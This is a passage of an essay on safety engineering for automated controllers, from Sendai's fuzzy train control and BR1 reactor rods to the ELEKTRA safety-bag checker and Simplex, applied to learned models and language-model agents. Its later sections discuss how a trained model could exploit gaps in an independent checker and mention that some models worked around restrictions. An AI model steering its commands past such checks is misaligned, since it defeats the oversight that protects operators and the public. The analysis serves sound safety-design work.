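| 6 | 60 cm short | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The controller moves to notch 5. If the last change had been only 1.1 seconds earlier, the comfort score would have been 0.2 and the controller would have stayed in notch 4 a moment longer. Once the predicted stop is within 20 cm, keeping the notch scores 1 and no change can score higher, so the controller stops making corrections that passengers would feel for little benefit.

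The prediction's accuracy depends on how well the controller estimates the brakes' effect. Whenever a notch has stayed the same for a fixed time, such as two seconds, the controller measures how quickly the train is slowing and uses that figure in later predictions. The controller is adaptive in this limited sense.

The version that drove the whole route weighed more criteria. *鉄道車両用制御エレクトロニクスの動向* (大村, 秋山 and 小野関, 1986), a survey of Hitachi's train electronics, lists them as safety, closeness to the target speed, comfort, stopping accuracy, energy use and punctuality. It describes a controller that adds up the scores for each command and issues the one with the highest total. Because the scores are added, a better score for comfort or energy use can offset a worse one for safety, so the safety score could make dangerous commands less likely but could not rule them out.

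Hitachi compared the fuzzy controller with PID control in a simulation of a 17-station line in "S City", evidently Sendai:

| | Fuzzy, up line | PID, up line | Fuzzy, down line | PID, down line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of stopping error | 5.38 cm | 11.57 cm | 7.05 cm | 10.68 cm |
| Largest stopping error | 10.45 cm | 33.49 cm | 25.36 cm | 34.38 cm |
| Energy used | 95.0 kWh | 97.3 kWh | 91.2 kWh | 94.3 kWh |
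| Journey time (min:s) | 28:01 | 28:01 | 27:58 | 28:03 |

In earlier simulations by Yasunobu and colleagues, which varied the brakes and the slope, fuzzy control also halved the number of notch changes. PID control followed a fixed speed curve better, but the engineers did not consider that important for driving a train.

After the line opened, 佐藤 and colleagues reported that comfort, stopping accuracy and energy use had improved, but they gave no figures. In workshop slides from the fuzzy-chip company Togai InfraLogic, Togai (1990) claimed that the system stopped three times as accurately and used 10% less power. Hitachi's own simulation supports an energy saving of only 2 to 3%.

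### What the train control could override

According to 佐藤 and colleagues, the fuzzy controller worked under the backup of automatic train control (ATC), which prevents collisions by limiting speed. *SAINT Integrated Signaling System with High Reliability and Safety* (Sasaki, Hondo and Ebuchi, 2008) describes the conventional Japanese form. Electrical circuits in the track detect which sections contain a train. Relay logic determines the permitted speed for each section behind that train and sends it through the track as a coded signal. Equipment on the following train receives the signal and enforces the limit.

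On Hitachi's trains, enforcement of the speed limit depended on a chip that did little except compare two speeds. 大村 and colleagues describe a circuit that takes the train's speed from a generator on the wheels, corrects it for wheel diameter, and commands the brakes if the speed is above the limit. The chip also detects a broken wire to the generator, a train rolling backwards, and its own faults. The designers used a type of circuit with a good record of failing safely, and took care to preserve that property when they shrank it onto a chip. A photograph in their paper shows the fuzzy controller in the left half of the on-board equipment and the ATC in the right half.

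The same paper gives the order of priority for a denser signalling system that Hitachi was then developing. In normal running, the fuzzy controller brakes smoothly, just inside the curve of permitted speed. If the train crosses the curve, the brakes stop it unconditionally. The fuzzy controller can therefore choose any speed below the limit, but it cannot change the limit or prevent the stop when the train exceeds it.

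All of this equipment was new, including the fully digital ATC receiver and speed check and Hitachi's own chip. The ATC was easier to trust because its task was narrow enough for engineers to specify in full and test case by case.

That narrowness also left gaps, because the separate system covered only the hazards that engineers could express as a speed on a section of track. A speed check does not detect a train that stops three metres past the platform doors, or one that brakes so sharply that a standing passenger falls. It also cannot detect a passenger caught at the platform edge, so Sendai relied on the driver to watch the platform on a screen in the cab as the train left.

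There is little public record of what the government required before it approved the fuzzy controller. 佐藤 and colleagues do not describe the approval. According to Togai's slides, the first proposal went to the government in 1978, and permission came after 300,000 simulations and 3,000 runs with empty trains. The slides give the wrong year for the opening, so these figures may also be wrong.

If they are right, the testing was thorough but could not have established safety by itself. At 28 minutes for each run over the whole line, 3,000 runs take 1,400 hours and 300,000 simulated runs take 140,000 hours. SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, far longer than either total. The runs could show that the controller drove well, but the argument that trains would not collide had to depend on the ATC.

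### Fuzzy control of reactors

Reactors already had separate protection systems, so nuclear engineers could make the same argument. Ruan and Benítez-Read (2005) reviewed four real applications of fuzzy control to reactors. Three were on research reactors: one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one in Mexico and Belgian Reactor 1 (BR1). The fourth was on Fugen, a Japanese heavy-water reactor that generated 165 megawatts of electricity.

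At Fugen, the fuzzy controller regulated the feedwater, which replaces the water that leaves the reactor as steam. It had to keep the water level steady in the steam drum, where the steam separates from the water. Ruan (1997) reports in *Fuzzy Logic in Nuclear Engineering* that the fuzzy controller let operators control the level more effectively than a conventional controller did, but he gives no figures. Feedwater is a relatively modest place to start because the controller moves water, not the rods that govern the nuclear reaction.

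The Belgian project went further and let a fuzzy controller move the control rods of BR1, an air-cooled research reactor at the nuclear research centre SCK CEN in Mol. The rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in slows the chain reaction and pulling them out speeds it up. One fine rod makes small corrections, and eight coarse rods move together to make larger ones. The ordinary controller was an on/off device that moved only the fine rod, and operators moved the coarse rods by hand.

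Ruan's fuzzy controller moved both the fine rod and the coarse rods. It sorted the difference between the actual and desired power into seven classes and the fine rod's position into five. Each of the 35 combinations had one command for the fine rod and another for the coarse rods. For instance, if the power was between 0.2% and 0.8% too high, the controller pushed the fine rod in a little, and if the power was more than 0.8% too high, it pushed the rod in further. When the fine rod reached the end of its range, the controller moved it back towards its starting position while the coarse rods slowly compensated.

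The fuzzy controller did not move the third set of rods, the safety rods used for fast shutdown. *Optimizing Nuclear Reactor Operation Using Soft Computing Techniques* (Entzinger and Ruan, 2006) explains that only an operator or a supervisory controller moves them. A fault in the fuzzy rules could drive the power up but could not hold the safety rods out of the core.

The project ran in stages from 1995 to 1999. *Initial Experiments on Fuzzy Control for Nuclear Reactor Operations* describes how the team first compared the fuzzy controller with the existing one, then built it into an industrial control computer, and finally let it control the reactor. For this last stage the team needed permission from AVN, the Brussels organisation that assessed the reactor's safety. *On-line experiments of controlling nuclear reactor power with fuzzy logic* (1999) reports that AVN allowed the experiment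 "for a temporary period". No other condition is on record. The controller ran for a year, only at steady power, as the project had intended from the start. BR1 then went back to its on/off controller.

Ruan had expected the difficulty, writing in 1997 that the word "fuzzy" had an "ominous sound" to nuclear engineers and that licensing the technique for nuclear use could be difficult and slow. *Implementation of adaptive fuzzy control for a real-time control demo-model* explains that safety regulations also made it unrealistic to do many experiments on the BR1 reactor, so the team built a water tank to test its methods.

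Entzinger and Ruan later simulated such a tank, with a large and a small valve representing the coarse and fine rods. An adaptive controller, which changed its own rules as it ran, often reached a new water level much faster than the fixed one, but with a slight overshoot. However, they judged it "almost impossible" to run such a controller on a real reactor under the safety regulations.

These accounts come from people who wanted reactors to adopt the technique and who blamed regulation. The benefit may also have been too small. A research reactor that runs at steady power for eight hours a day has little use for a more advanced controller, and the on/off device was already installed.

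Unlike the fuzzy controller at Sendai, the one at BR1 did not become permanent, even though it also had separate protection. One possible reason is that a reactor's controller affects how often the protection has to act. This effect can be beneficial. Huang, Lee and Edwards (2002), in *Fuzzy Logic Control Application in a Nuclear Power Plant*, found in simulations that fuzzy controllers acted more mildly than conventional ones, and suggested that this "may reduce challenges to safety systems". Either way, an assessor cannot ignore the controller just because the protection is separate.

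### Three premises

The argument for separate protection depends on three things being true of the plant.

Engineers must be able to state each hazard as a limit on something they can measure, such as a train's speed on a given section of track, or a reactor's power and how fast it is rising. A train going too fast is dangerous whether the cause is a wrong fuzzy rule, a worn brake or a driver who has fainted, so the designers of the protection do not need to predict how the controller will fail. But the protection does not cover hazards that the designers did not think of or that no sensor detects.

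The plant must also be able to reach a safe state in time. Consider a train at 70 km/h with the brakes that Yasunobu and colleagues assumed in their simulation. It needs about 132 metres to stop with the brakes at nominal strength, and about 189 metres if they are 30% weaker. The permitted speed must therefore start to fall from 70 km/h at least 189 metres before the obstacle, plus an allowance for the delay before the brakes take hold. Engineers must also assume that when the train reaches the limit, the controller is giving the worst command it physically can, such as full power. Otherwise safety would still depend on the controller behaving normally, which the protection is supposed to make unnecessary.

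The controller must be unable to disable the protection system. At BR1, the fuzzy controller did not move the safety rods. Separate equipment makes it easier to show that the controller cannot disable the protection, but any connections between the two also need checking. If they share a speed sensor, one bad reading affects both. If they share a power supply or a computer network, a fault in the controller may stop the protection from working. A maintenance port that lets someone change the protection limits is a weak point even if the controller never uses it.

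### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, apply this reasoning to learned models in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They think too much effort goes into making the AI itself safe. Since testing alone cannot establish enough reliability, engineers who want "safe AI" must look inside the model or constrain it. They can choose a simpler technique, control what the model learns, or reject any output that breaks a rule. Each option restricts the model. For example, if a monitor discards every command it does not recognise as acceptable, the model cannot use a better command that the monitor fails to recognise.

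Their alternative, "safe use of AI", is to apply the model to the job it is good at and leave safety to something else. They point out that people rarely adopt AI to improve safety. For instance, a car's adaptive cruise control can use AI to drive more smoothly, while a separate function uses radar and simple rules to prevent collisions.

The paper describes two ways of adding AI to an existing plant. In the first, the plant already has an independent safety function, which the engineers keep, and they add the AI next to the old controller. In each cycle of the control loop, a monitor uses the state of the plant to determine whether the AI or the old controller acts next. The safety argument hardly changes. Engineers only have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. The AI can even keep learning while it runs, because the argument does not depend on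 how the AI works.

In the second case, safety depends on the old controller itself, which has no backup. Winther and Fredriksen then require evidence that the monitor will detect when the plant has left its defined bounds and hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. They prefer the first arrangement, but consider the second workable if the plant changes slowly enough for the handover to happen in time.

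They concede that unexpected behaviour by the AI will probably trigger the safety functions, so the plant may stop when nothing was really wrong. The first arrangement includes a monitor only to give control back to the old controller before a shutdown is necessary. Somebody has to develop that monitor and document that all the parts are independent of one another. They accept these drawbacks because, in their view, doing so turns a safety problem into a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence.

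A separate protection system does not remove all the danger from a controller's mistakes, because protection sometimes fails, and the more often the plant relies on it, the more often a failure will matter. If the plant reaches its limit once a year, a protection function that fails on 1 occasion in 200 lets a danger through about once in 200 years. If a learned model takes the plant to the limit once a month, the same function lets one through about once in 17 years. Needless shutdowns can also carry risks. A cement kiln has to go through its risky start-up again, and a train that stops in a tunnel may have to be evacuated. The safety case should therefore include the number of unwanted shutdowns, and a plant that adopts a learned model should measure it from the first day.

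Another limit is that engineers have no simpler device to hand the safety task to if only a learned model can recognise the hazard, such as a child about to step off the kerb. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could keep to its lane by following a cable under the road, which would be simple to verify but would mean digging up every road. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, such as autonomous driving.

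### Learned controllers and general-purpose agents

For a learned model that drives a train or runs a plant, the first two premises hold about as well as they did in 1987. The track circuits and the ATC work the same way regardless of what chooses the notch, and a stopped train is just as safe. The limits on a reactor's power do not change either. But the controller can behave differently below the limit. Training that rewards a model for output or speed may teach it to run the plant close to the limit all day, which leaves less room for a faulty sensor or a slow valve. The protection still works in principle, but its designers should recheck their margins.

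A recent experiment used the same arrangement as BR1, but with a learned model in place of the fuzzy rules. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test on PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. A model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results, adjusted the reactor's power by moving an auxiliary control rod. The calculations ran partly on computers in Idaho, and nobody at the reactor moved the rods by hand. Chris Ritter, who directs AI work at the laboratory, said the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say".

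As at BR1, the model made small corrections to hold the power steady, which is the easiest task for a controller and the least likely to test the protection. The laboratory does not report whether the protection had to act. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025) notes that PUR-1 was then the only facility with a US licence for a fully digital safety and control system. The separation there has to come from the design of the system, because the protection is not a set of relays that software cannot reach. When commands arrive over a network from another state, engineers must show that the same route does not lead to the safety controls.

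A general-purpose language-model agent is much harder to protect in this way. Some of its dangers have measurable limits. A bank can refuse any payment above 100 euros, and a mail server can block messages after the first 20 in an hour, without any information about the agent. But no sensor measures whether an email discloses a secret or whether a piece of code will damage someone else's computer. The harm depends on what the words mean and who receives them, and a device that could assess that reliably would be about as complex as the agent.

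The second premise fails more plainly, because no single safe state covers everything an agent might be doing. Cutting the power to a train's motors and applying the brakes ends the danger within seconds, but switching off an agent only prevents its next action and does not recall an email it has already sent. Stopping can even cause damage. If an agent has deleted the old copy of a customer database and not finished writing the new one, stopping it leaves the company worse off than letting it continue.

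Engineers can sometimes create a safe state by restricting the agent's job. If an agent works on a copy of the database, engineers can stop it at any moment because the original is untouched. A mail server that holds each message for ten minutes gives someone time to cancel it. These measures restore the conditions the argument needs, but only for the actions they cover. Each also removes some of the freedom that made a general-purpose agent attractive.

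## An independent checker that can veto commands

In railway signalling, engineers want to catch a wrong command before it reaches the signal, because correcting it afterwards may be too late. If a signal turns green for an occupied track, the driver of a second train can cause a collision by obeying it. A speed check, by contrast, can wait until a train goes too fast, because the brakes still have time to work.

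Austrian engineers used an expert system as the checker in the signalling system ELEKTRA. Conventional software decided how to set the signals and the points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. The rule-based expert system checked the commands and could refuse them. This reversed the arrangement at Sendai and BR1, where conventional equipment guarded against the mistakes of an AI technique.

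### Two programs for one station

ELEKTRA is an interlocking, the part of a signalling system that keeps trains off conflicting routes. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of signalling equipment, began developing it in 1985. The company used three copies of each computer, and a failed copy could rejoin the other two while the system kept running. If each copy is out of service 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, at least two of the three are out together about three millionths of the time.

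But three copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so the company also built two channels with different designs, one to issue the commands and the other to check them.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype of the checker. It held about 100 to 200 safety assertions, each written as an if-then rule in OPS83, a programming language for rule-based systems.

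An engineer writing a conventional program for a station works out sequences, such as what to do when a signaller requests a route or when the points fail to move, and the typical mistake is to overlook one. An engineer writing an assertion instead describes one dangerous state, such as two green signals leading to the same track, without asking how the station might get into it. The assertion can therefore catch a dangerous command that results from a sequence neither engineer foresaw.

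### One route through both channels

This invented, much simplified example shows how the channels work together. A signaller requests a route from signal A, at the entrance to a station, to platform 2. The conventional program looks up the route, which uses track sections 11 and 12 and needs points 5 set to the left. It finds both sections empty, reserves them and prepares to move the points. Moving points under a train can derail it, so the checker has an assertion that forbids this. The sensors show no train on the points, so the checker lets the command through.

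When the points have moved and locked, the conventional program prepares to turn signal A green. The checker now applies its assertions about signals:

| Safety assertion | What the equipment reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every section of the route is empty | Sections 11 and 12 are empty | Pass |
| The points lie in the right direction and are locked | Points 5 are left and locked | Pass |
| No other green signal leads onto the same track | Signal D is green and leads onto section 12 | Veto |

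The conventional program should have detected the conflict with signal D without the checker. But suppose a signaller had cancelled D's route a moment earlier, and the program deleted the reservation before D had gone back to red. The program's records would then show no conflict. The checker uses D's reported state instead of those records, so it refuses the command and signal A stays red.

Now suppose a different fault makes the program set a route to platform 3. If that track is empty and its points are locked, the checker lets the command through. The passengers are on the wrong platform, but nobody is in danger. The checker has no timetable and no rules for which train should go first, which keeps its rule base small.

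A veto is a safety measure here because a red signal keeps the train stopped, which is a safe state. But if an unnecessary veto keeps the signal red, staff may have to authorise the driver to pass it, and the train then moves without the interlocking's protection.

### Making the rule engine predictable

An expert system that advises an operator can take a few seconds longer on a busy day, but a checker has to keep up with events at the station. The rule languages of the 1980s were not built for real-time use. Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988), in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, wrote that their language, PAMELA, "was born out of frustration" with the existing tools. PAMELA replaced OPS83 in ELEKTRA's checker. By 1988 the company was also using it for an expert system with hundreds of rules that monitored railway stations.

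A simple inference engine compares every fact with every rule each time something changes. PAMELA built on a faster method called Rete, which stores partial matches, so when section 11 becomes occupied, the engine tests only the conditions that this change affects. Barachini and Theuretzbacher also made it faster to remove facts, which matters in a station because facts disappear constantly as sections change between empty and occupied. To find the matches it had to delete, OPS83 repeated the tests it had run when the fact was added. PAMELA kept a count of those matches and could stop searching once it had deleted the last one.

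Even a fast engine could mishandle a message that arrived while it was busy. Suppose a new fact should produce 12 rule matches, and the engine has recorded six when a message cancels the fact. If the engine handles the message at once, it deletes the six matches, returns to its interrupted work and adds the other six. It now holds six matches for a fact that is no longer true, such as that a train is in a section it has already left.

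PAMELA prevented this by making each update indivisible. Messages that arrived during an update waited in a queue, and urgent ones had their own higher-priority queue. The engine emptied the queues after each update, and programmers could also make it do so at chosen points inside a long rule. They could also mark a rule as a "demon", which ran as soon as its conditions matched, even if another rule was halfway through. The interrupted rule might then resume with facts that the demon had changed. PAMELA offered functions to check for this, but the programmer had to remember to use them.

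These measures put events in a reliable order and shortened delays, but they did not set an upper limit on the time a check could take. Barachini and Theuretzbacher measured total running times on standard test programs, and in one case PAMELA was about twice as fast as OPS83. One of their optimisations saved time if about 10% of the combinations of facts passed a test but added time if 50% did, so speed depended on what was happening in the station. If a signal is still red, a late answer only delays a train. A late answer is dangerous when the signal is already green and something enters the track ahead of the train, and a demon suits that case.

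### ELEKTRA in service

The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989. By 1995, when Kantz and Koza described their experience with it, about 15 were running and the company was installing more. Even if all 15 had run continuously since 1989, they would have accumulated fewer than 800,000 hours, far too few to demonstrate SIL 4. The case for ELEKTRA's safety therefore had to be based on its design.

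The railway was satisfied enough to keep buying it. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports the delivery of an ELEKTRA system with 188 sets of points to the marshalling yard at Wels. Alcatel called it the largest electronic interlocking operating in Austria. Thales, which later took over the business, says ELEKTRA is also used in Hungary, Bulgaria and Switzerland, and rates it at SIL 4.

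The company continued to have different designs check each other. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, of Thales in Austria, describe a common computer platform for railway applications, launched in 2001. They planned more support for diverse software and hardware in its next generation, to keep the same level of safety as the technology changed.

### Safe, not necessarily correct

IEC 61508, the general safety standard, calls this kind of checker a "safety bag". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reproduces the 2000 text of the standard's part on techniques, IEC 61508-7, describes it as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. It only ensures that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer is heading for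 a hazardous state, either it or the safety bag must return the system to a safe state. The safety bag itself should meet the appropriate SIL, so the most rigorous work goes into the smaller program.

The clause cites a single paper, on using AI techniques to improve software safety. A standard that Lundteigen reads as ruling out artificial intelligence therefore relies on AI research for one of its techniques. The cited paper very likely describes ELEKTRA, although the reference names neither the system nor an author. Nejdl and colleagues presented their ELEKTRA prototype in Innsbruck in 1986, probably the same year as the cited paper, and the title of Peter Klein's 1991 article on ELEKTRA uses the standard's term, calling it a "safety-bag expert system". The paper's date is uncertain because the reference places "SAFECOMP 88" in Sarlat, France, in October 1986, while Bishop's *Review of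 Software Design Diversity* (1995) places the 1988 conference in Fulda, Germany.

Unlike a protection system, which watches the plant, a safety bag examines what the main computer is about to do.

A safety bag also differs from diverse programming, in which separate teams write the whole program from the same specification and the system compares the answers. For a plant with a safe state, IEC 61508-7 suggests requiring all the versions to agree and going to the safe state if they don't. Bishop describes a difficulty with this in railway signalling, where two trains may approach the same junction and the interlocking can stop either one and let the other pass. Two correct programs may choose differently, so their designers have to add points where the programs settle on a common choice. A safety bag avoids this because it can accept either choice.

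### Programs that make the same mistake

A second program is of little use if it fails in the same cases as the first. In the 1980s, many engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each failed once in 10,000 cases would both fail in the same case only once in 100 million.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

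Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together. Given their individual failure rates, only about 127 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. These errors came from the difficulty of the problem, so keeping the programmers apart could not prevent them.

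The researchers answered critics of the result in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Some critics had objected to the use of students. Bishop adds that the missile problem may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many internal errors until particular inputs expose them in several versions at once. Later experiments with better specifications and more testing produced fewer shared faults. Even so, in a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a navigation program, majority voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate only by a factor of four compared with a single version.

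ELEKTRA's design avoids some of these problems. The 27 students solved the same problem from the same document, whereas a safety bag has a different specification and an easier task. Charpentier notes in *Common mode faults in safety systems* that changing the programming language does little to reduce shared errors, and ranks different algorithms and program structures as more effective. ELEKTRA's channels differed in their whole approach as well as in language.

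The two channels can still share errors, because both need data on the station's layout. If the plans leave out a place where two tracks cross, the conventional program may set conflicting routes across it, and the checker will have no assertion to stop them. Both channels also depend on the railway's judgement of what is dangerous. Bishop considers diverse software a viable choice for interlocking partly because railways have settled their requirements over a long time.

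Even a few mistakes shared by the main program and the checker can greatly increase the rate of unsafe commands. Suppose the main program issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses 1 in 20,000 of them. Together they let through 5 unsafe commands per billion hours, which is within SIL 4. If 1 unsafe command in 200 comes from a shared mistake, the rate is 100 times higher and the system reaches only SIL 2.

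Testing cannot settle which of these figures is right. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses no more than 1 unsafe command in 20,000, engineers would have to test it on about 60,000 unsafe commands typical of the main program's real mistakes, and it would have to catch them all. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Engineers have to base their case for independence on how they built the two programs.

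### Taking over instead of refusing

A veto is enough only where it is safe to send no command. An aircraft in flight needs some command at every moment, so its checker must also supply a replacement for any command it rejects.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly, and a decision module that chooses between them. The complex controller normally runs the plant. The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the plant is in danger, while the simple controller can still recover. Winther and Fredriksen's second arrangement, in which a monitor hands control from an AI back to the old controller, follows the same pattern.

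In aviation, the general name for such designs is run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, in 2017. The standard first covered unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify by the usual methods, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. It lets designers base their proof of safety on the monitor and the backup.

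An automatic system used on American F-16 fighters since 2014 shows how the switch can work, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. It continuously predicts whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground by rolling upright and pulling up. When almost no margin is left and the pilot has not reacted, it flies this manoeuvre and then returns control. The system needs no information about the purpose of the flight, and because it acts only at the last moment, it seldom interferes with a pilot who is deliberately flying low.

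In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace applied F3269 to a neural network that guided a taxiing aircraft. Several different kinds of monitors checked for unsafe behaviour, and the aircraft stayed safe in the demonstration even when the network had defects. Safety is easier to maintain during taxiing, since an aircraft on the ground can usually just stop.

### Checking a learned model

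A safety bag is an independent checker that can veto commands. It can work for a learned model only if engineers can say which commands are safe without knowing what the commands are meant to achieve, and if the model has no influence on the checker. Both conditions held for the main program in a railway station.

The first condition holds for some learned models. A railway could use one to set the order in which trains enter a busy station, while the existing interlocking blocks unsafe routes. A bad model would then cause delays, but the rules for a safe route would stay the same. Checking commands is harder in road traffic. Braking sharply is the right response to a child in the road, but it can cause a collision if a lorry is close behind, so the checker has to interpret much more of the scene to tell these cases apart. Fixed limits on what a controller may do avoid that difficulty, but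 only for dangers that engineers can express in numbers.

For a general-purpose agent, whether a command is safe often depends on what the user wanted. The same command to delete 5,000 customer records is correct if the company asked the agent to remove people who closed their accounts, and a serious mistake if it asked for a list of them. A checker could require a person's approval for every large deletion, but that brings back the problems of relying on a human operator. Otherwise the checker has to work out what the request meant, which is much of the agent's own job.

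A second language model could check the commands, but it may share the first one's errors. Two models trained on largely the same text can misread an ambiguous request in the same way, much as the students made the same mistake about angles. If the checker also relies on the agent's description of what it is doing, one false statement can cause both to err. The checker is safer if it examines the command itself and gets its information about the database directly.

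Training a model can also weaken a checker, by pushing the model's mistakes towards the gaps in the checker's rules. Nothing pushed the mistakes of ELEKTRA's conventional program towards such gaps. If training rewards a model whenever a command passes the checker and completes the task, it favours the unsafe commands that the checker misses. A checker that catches 99.9% of ordinary mistakes may then catch far fewer of the model's. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their models had worked around restrictions.

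The checker is harder to bypass if it runs on separate hardware, the agent lacks the access rights to change it, and no command takes effect without its approval. These measures don't stop harmful commands that the checker approves. Engineers need people or programs to search for such commands, and they have to repeat the search whenever they retrain the model.

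## Limits on control actions that keep recovery possible

ELEKTRA's checker judged each command by the state of the station at that moment. Plants that respond with a delay need a further check, because an action that is harmless now can leave too little time to correct it later. In the 1980s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote such a check for a research reactor's digital controller. The controller could keep raising the power only while the control rod, moving back at its normal speed, could still stop the rise at the target.

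The same reactor also ran under a fuzzy controller, and similar checks now appear in "safety filters" for learned models that drive trains.

### Why the rod has to turn back early

The MIT Research Reactor produces up to 5 megawatts of heat. Its users study materials, test electronics for spacecraft and develop cancer treatments. For these uses, the operators often have to change the reactor's power, whereas BR1's fuzzy controller only had to hold power steady.

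A chain reaction continues at a constant rate when the neutrons from each fission cause, on average, one more fission. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. At zero reactivity the power can stay steady, and with positive reactivity it tends to rise. Pulling out a control rod adds reactivity, and pushing it in removes some.

Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at the moment of fission. Just under 1% are delayed and come from the radioactive decay of fission products, about 12 seconds later on average. MIT's engineers measured reactivity in mbeta, where 1,000 mbeta equals the delayed fraction. At a reactivity of 1,000 mbeta, the prompt neutrons could sustain the reaction by themselves, and the power would rise far too fast for an ordinary rod to control.

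Delayed neutrons slow the reactor's response enough to make it manageable, but their number depends on the power several seconds earlier. When rising power reaches its target, the delayed neutrons are still increasing. To hold the power there, the rod must reduce the prompt neutrons as fast as the delayed ones increase. Because the rod's speed is limited, it has to start moving back in before the power reaches the target. Human operators learn from experience when to do this.

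*Considerations in the Design and Implementation of Control Laws* (Bernard and Lanning, 1992) describes two tests of a simple controller that did not make this allowance. The controller pulled the rod out at constant speed until the power reached the target, subject to a limit on how fast the power could rise. When the engineers relaxed that limit in March 1984, the controller added more reactivity than it could remove in time, and the power overshot.

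In an April 1983 test, the rod began in a part of its travel where moving it has little effect. The controller pulled it all the way out to get enough reactivity. From there, pushing it back in did almost nothing at first, and the power overshot again. Bernard and Lanning remark that something like this happened at Chernobyl. Their tests exceeded only the experiment's limits, which were well below the reactor's.

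### Feasibility of control

Control theorists call a system controllable if some sequence of commands can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. A reactor can meet that definition even if its power goes far past the target before coming back. *Application of the “Reactivity Constraint Approach” to Automatic Reactor Control* (Bernard, Henry and Lanning, 1988) therefore uses a stricter definition, in which control is feasible if a given rod can bring the reactor to the desired steady power without overshooting by more than a set tolerance. This excludes larger overshoots and every state from which the rod could no longer prevent one.

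For a power increase, they express the condition as a comparison of two times. In slightly simplified notation it is

(*ρ* − *r*/*λ*) ÷ *r* ≤ *τ* × ln(*P*target ÷ *P*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ρ* | The net reactivity now, from the rods and from effects such as temperature |
| *r* | The fastest rate at which the rod can change the reactivity |
| *λ* | An average decay rate for the sources of delayed neutrons, weighted towards the short-lived ones |
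| *τ* | The reactor period, which is the time the power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its present rate |
| *P* and *P*target | The present power and the desired power |
| ln | The natural logarithm |

*r*/*λ* is the reactivity that the rod can offset just by reversing direction, because its inward movement cuts the prompt neutrons while the delayed ones are still growing. The left side is therefore the time the rod needs to remove the reactivity above that amount. The right side is the time left before the power reaches the target if it keeps growing at its present rate.

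Suppose power is being raised from 1 to 3 MW with a rod that can remove 8.15 mbeta per second, the rate in a December 1985 test. At MIT, *λ* was 0.407 per second at steady power, so reversing the rod can offset 8.15/0.407 = 20 mbeta. If the reactivity has reached 150 mbeta and the period is 55 seconds, the rod needs (150 − 20)/8.15 = 16.0 seconds to remove the remaining 130 mbeta.

| Power | Time available | Time required | Does the condition hold? |
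|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 MW | 38.1 s | 16.0 s | Yes |
| 2.0 MW | 22.3 s | 16.0 s | Yes |
| 2.2 MW | 17.1 s | 16.0 s | Yes |
| 2.25 MW | 15.8 s | 16.0 s | No |

The two times are equal at 2.24 MW. If the rod is still moving outwards, it must stop there, and if stopping is not enough, it must start moving in. Moving it in lengthens the period, which increases the time available. If the condition then holds again, the rod pauses until the next violation, so it goes in by steps. In the actual test, where the reactivity and period varied, the rod began moving in at 2.25 MW and the power levelled off at 3 MW.

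A weak rod, however, would be too slow. If it can remove only 2 mbeta per second, it needs 73 seconds to deal with 150 mbeta, but even at 1 MW the power would reach its target in 60 seconds. The condition would have stopped the rod long before the reactivity got that high. When the team repeated the 1983 and 1984 tests with a constraint of this kind, the power did not overshoot in either.

The designers left some helpful effects out of the calculation. As a reactor heats up, the rising temperature usually reduces its reactivity, which makes the power easier to level. But that reduction stops once the temperature settles, perhaps before the rod has removed enough reactivity. A controller that relied on it could then be unable to prevent an overshoot.

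Because of this caution, the reactor in the 1985 test completed the first 80% of the power increase quickly and the rest slowly. An earlier form of the constraint, based on a different average of the decay rates, would have allowed about 100 mbeta of reactivity near the target instead of 20. In the worked example, the rod would then not have had to move until the power reached 2.70 MW. The team preferred the newer equation because it avoided a term that was hard to measure during operation. A stricter rule, requiring that the rod be able to level the power at any moment and not just at the target, would have limited the reactivity to 20 mbeta throughout.

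### What the regulator approved

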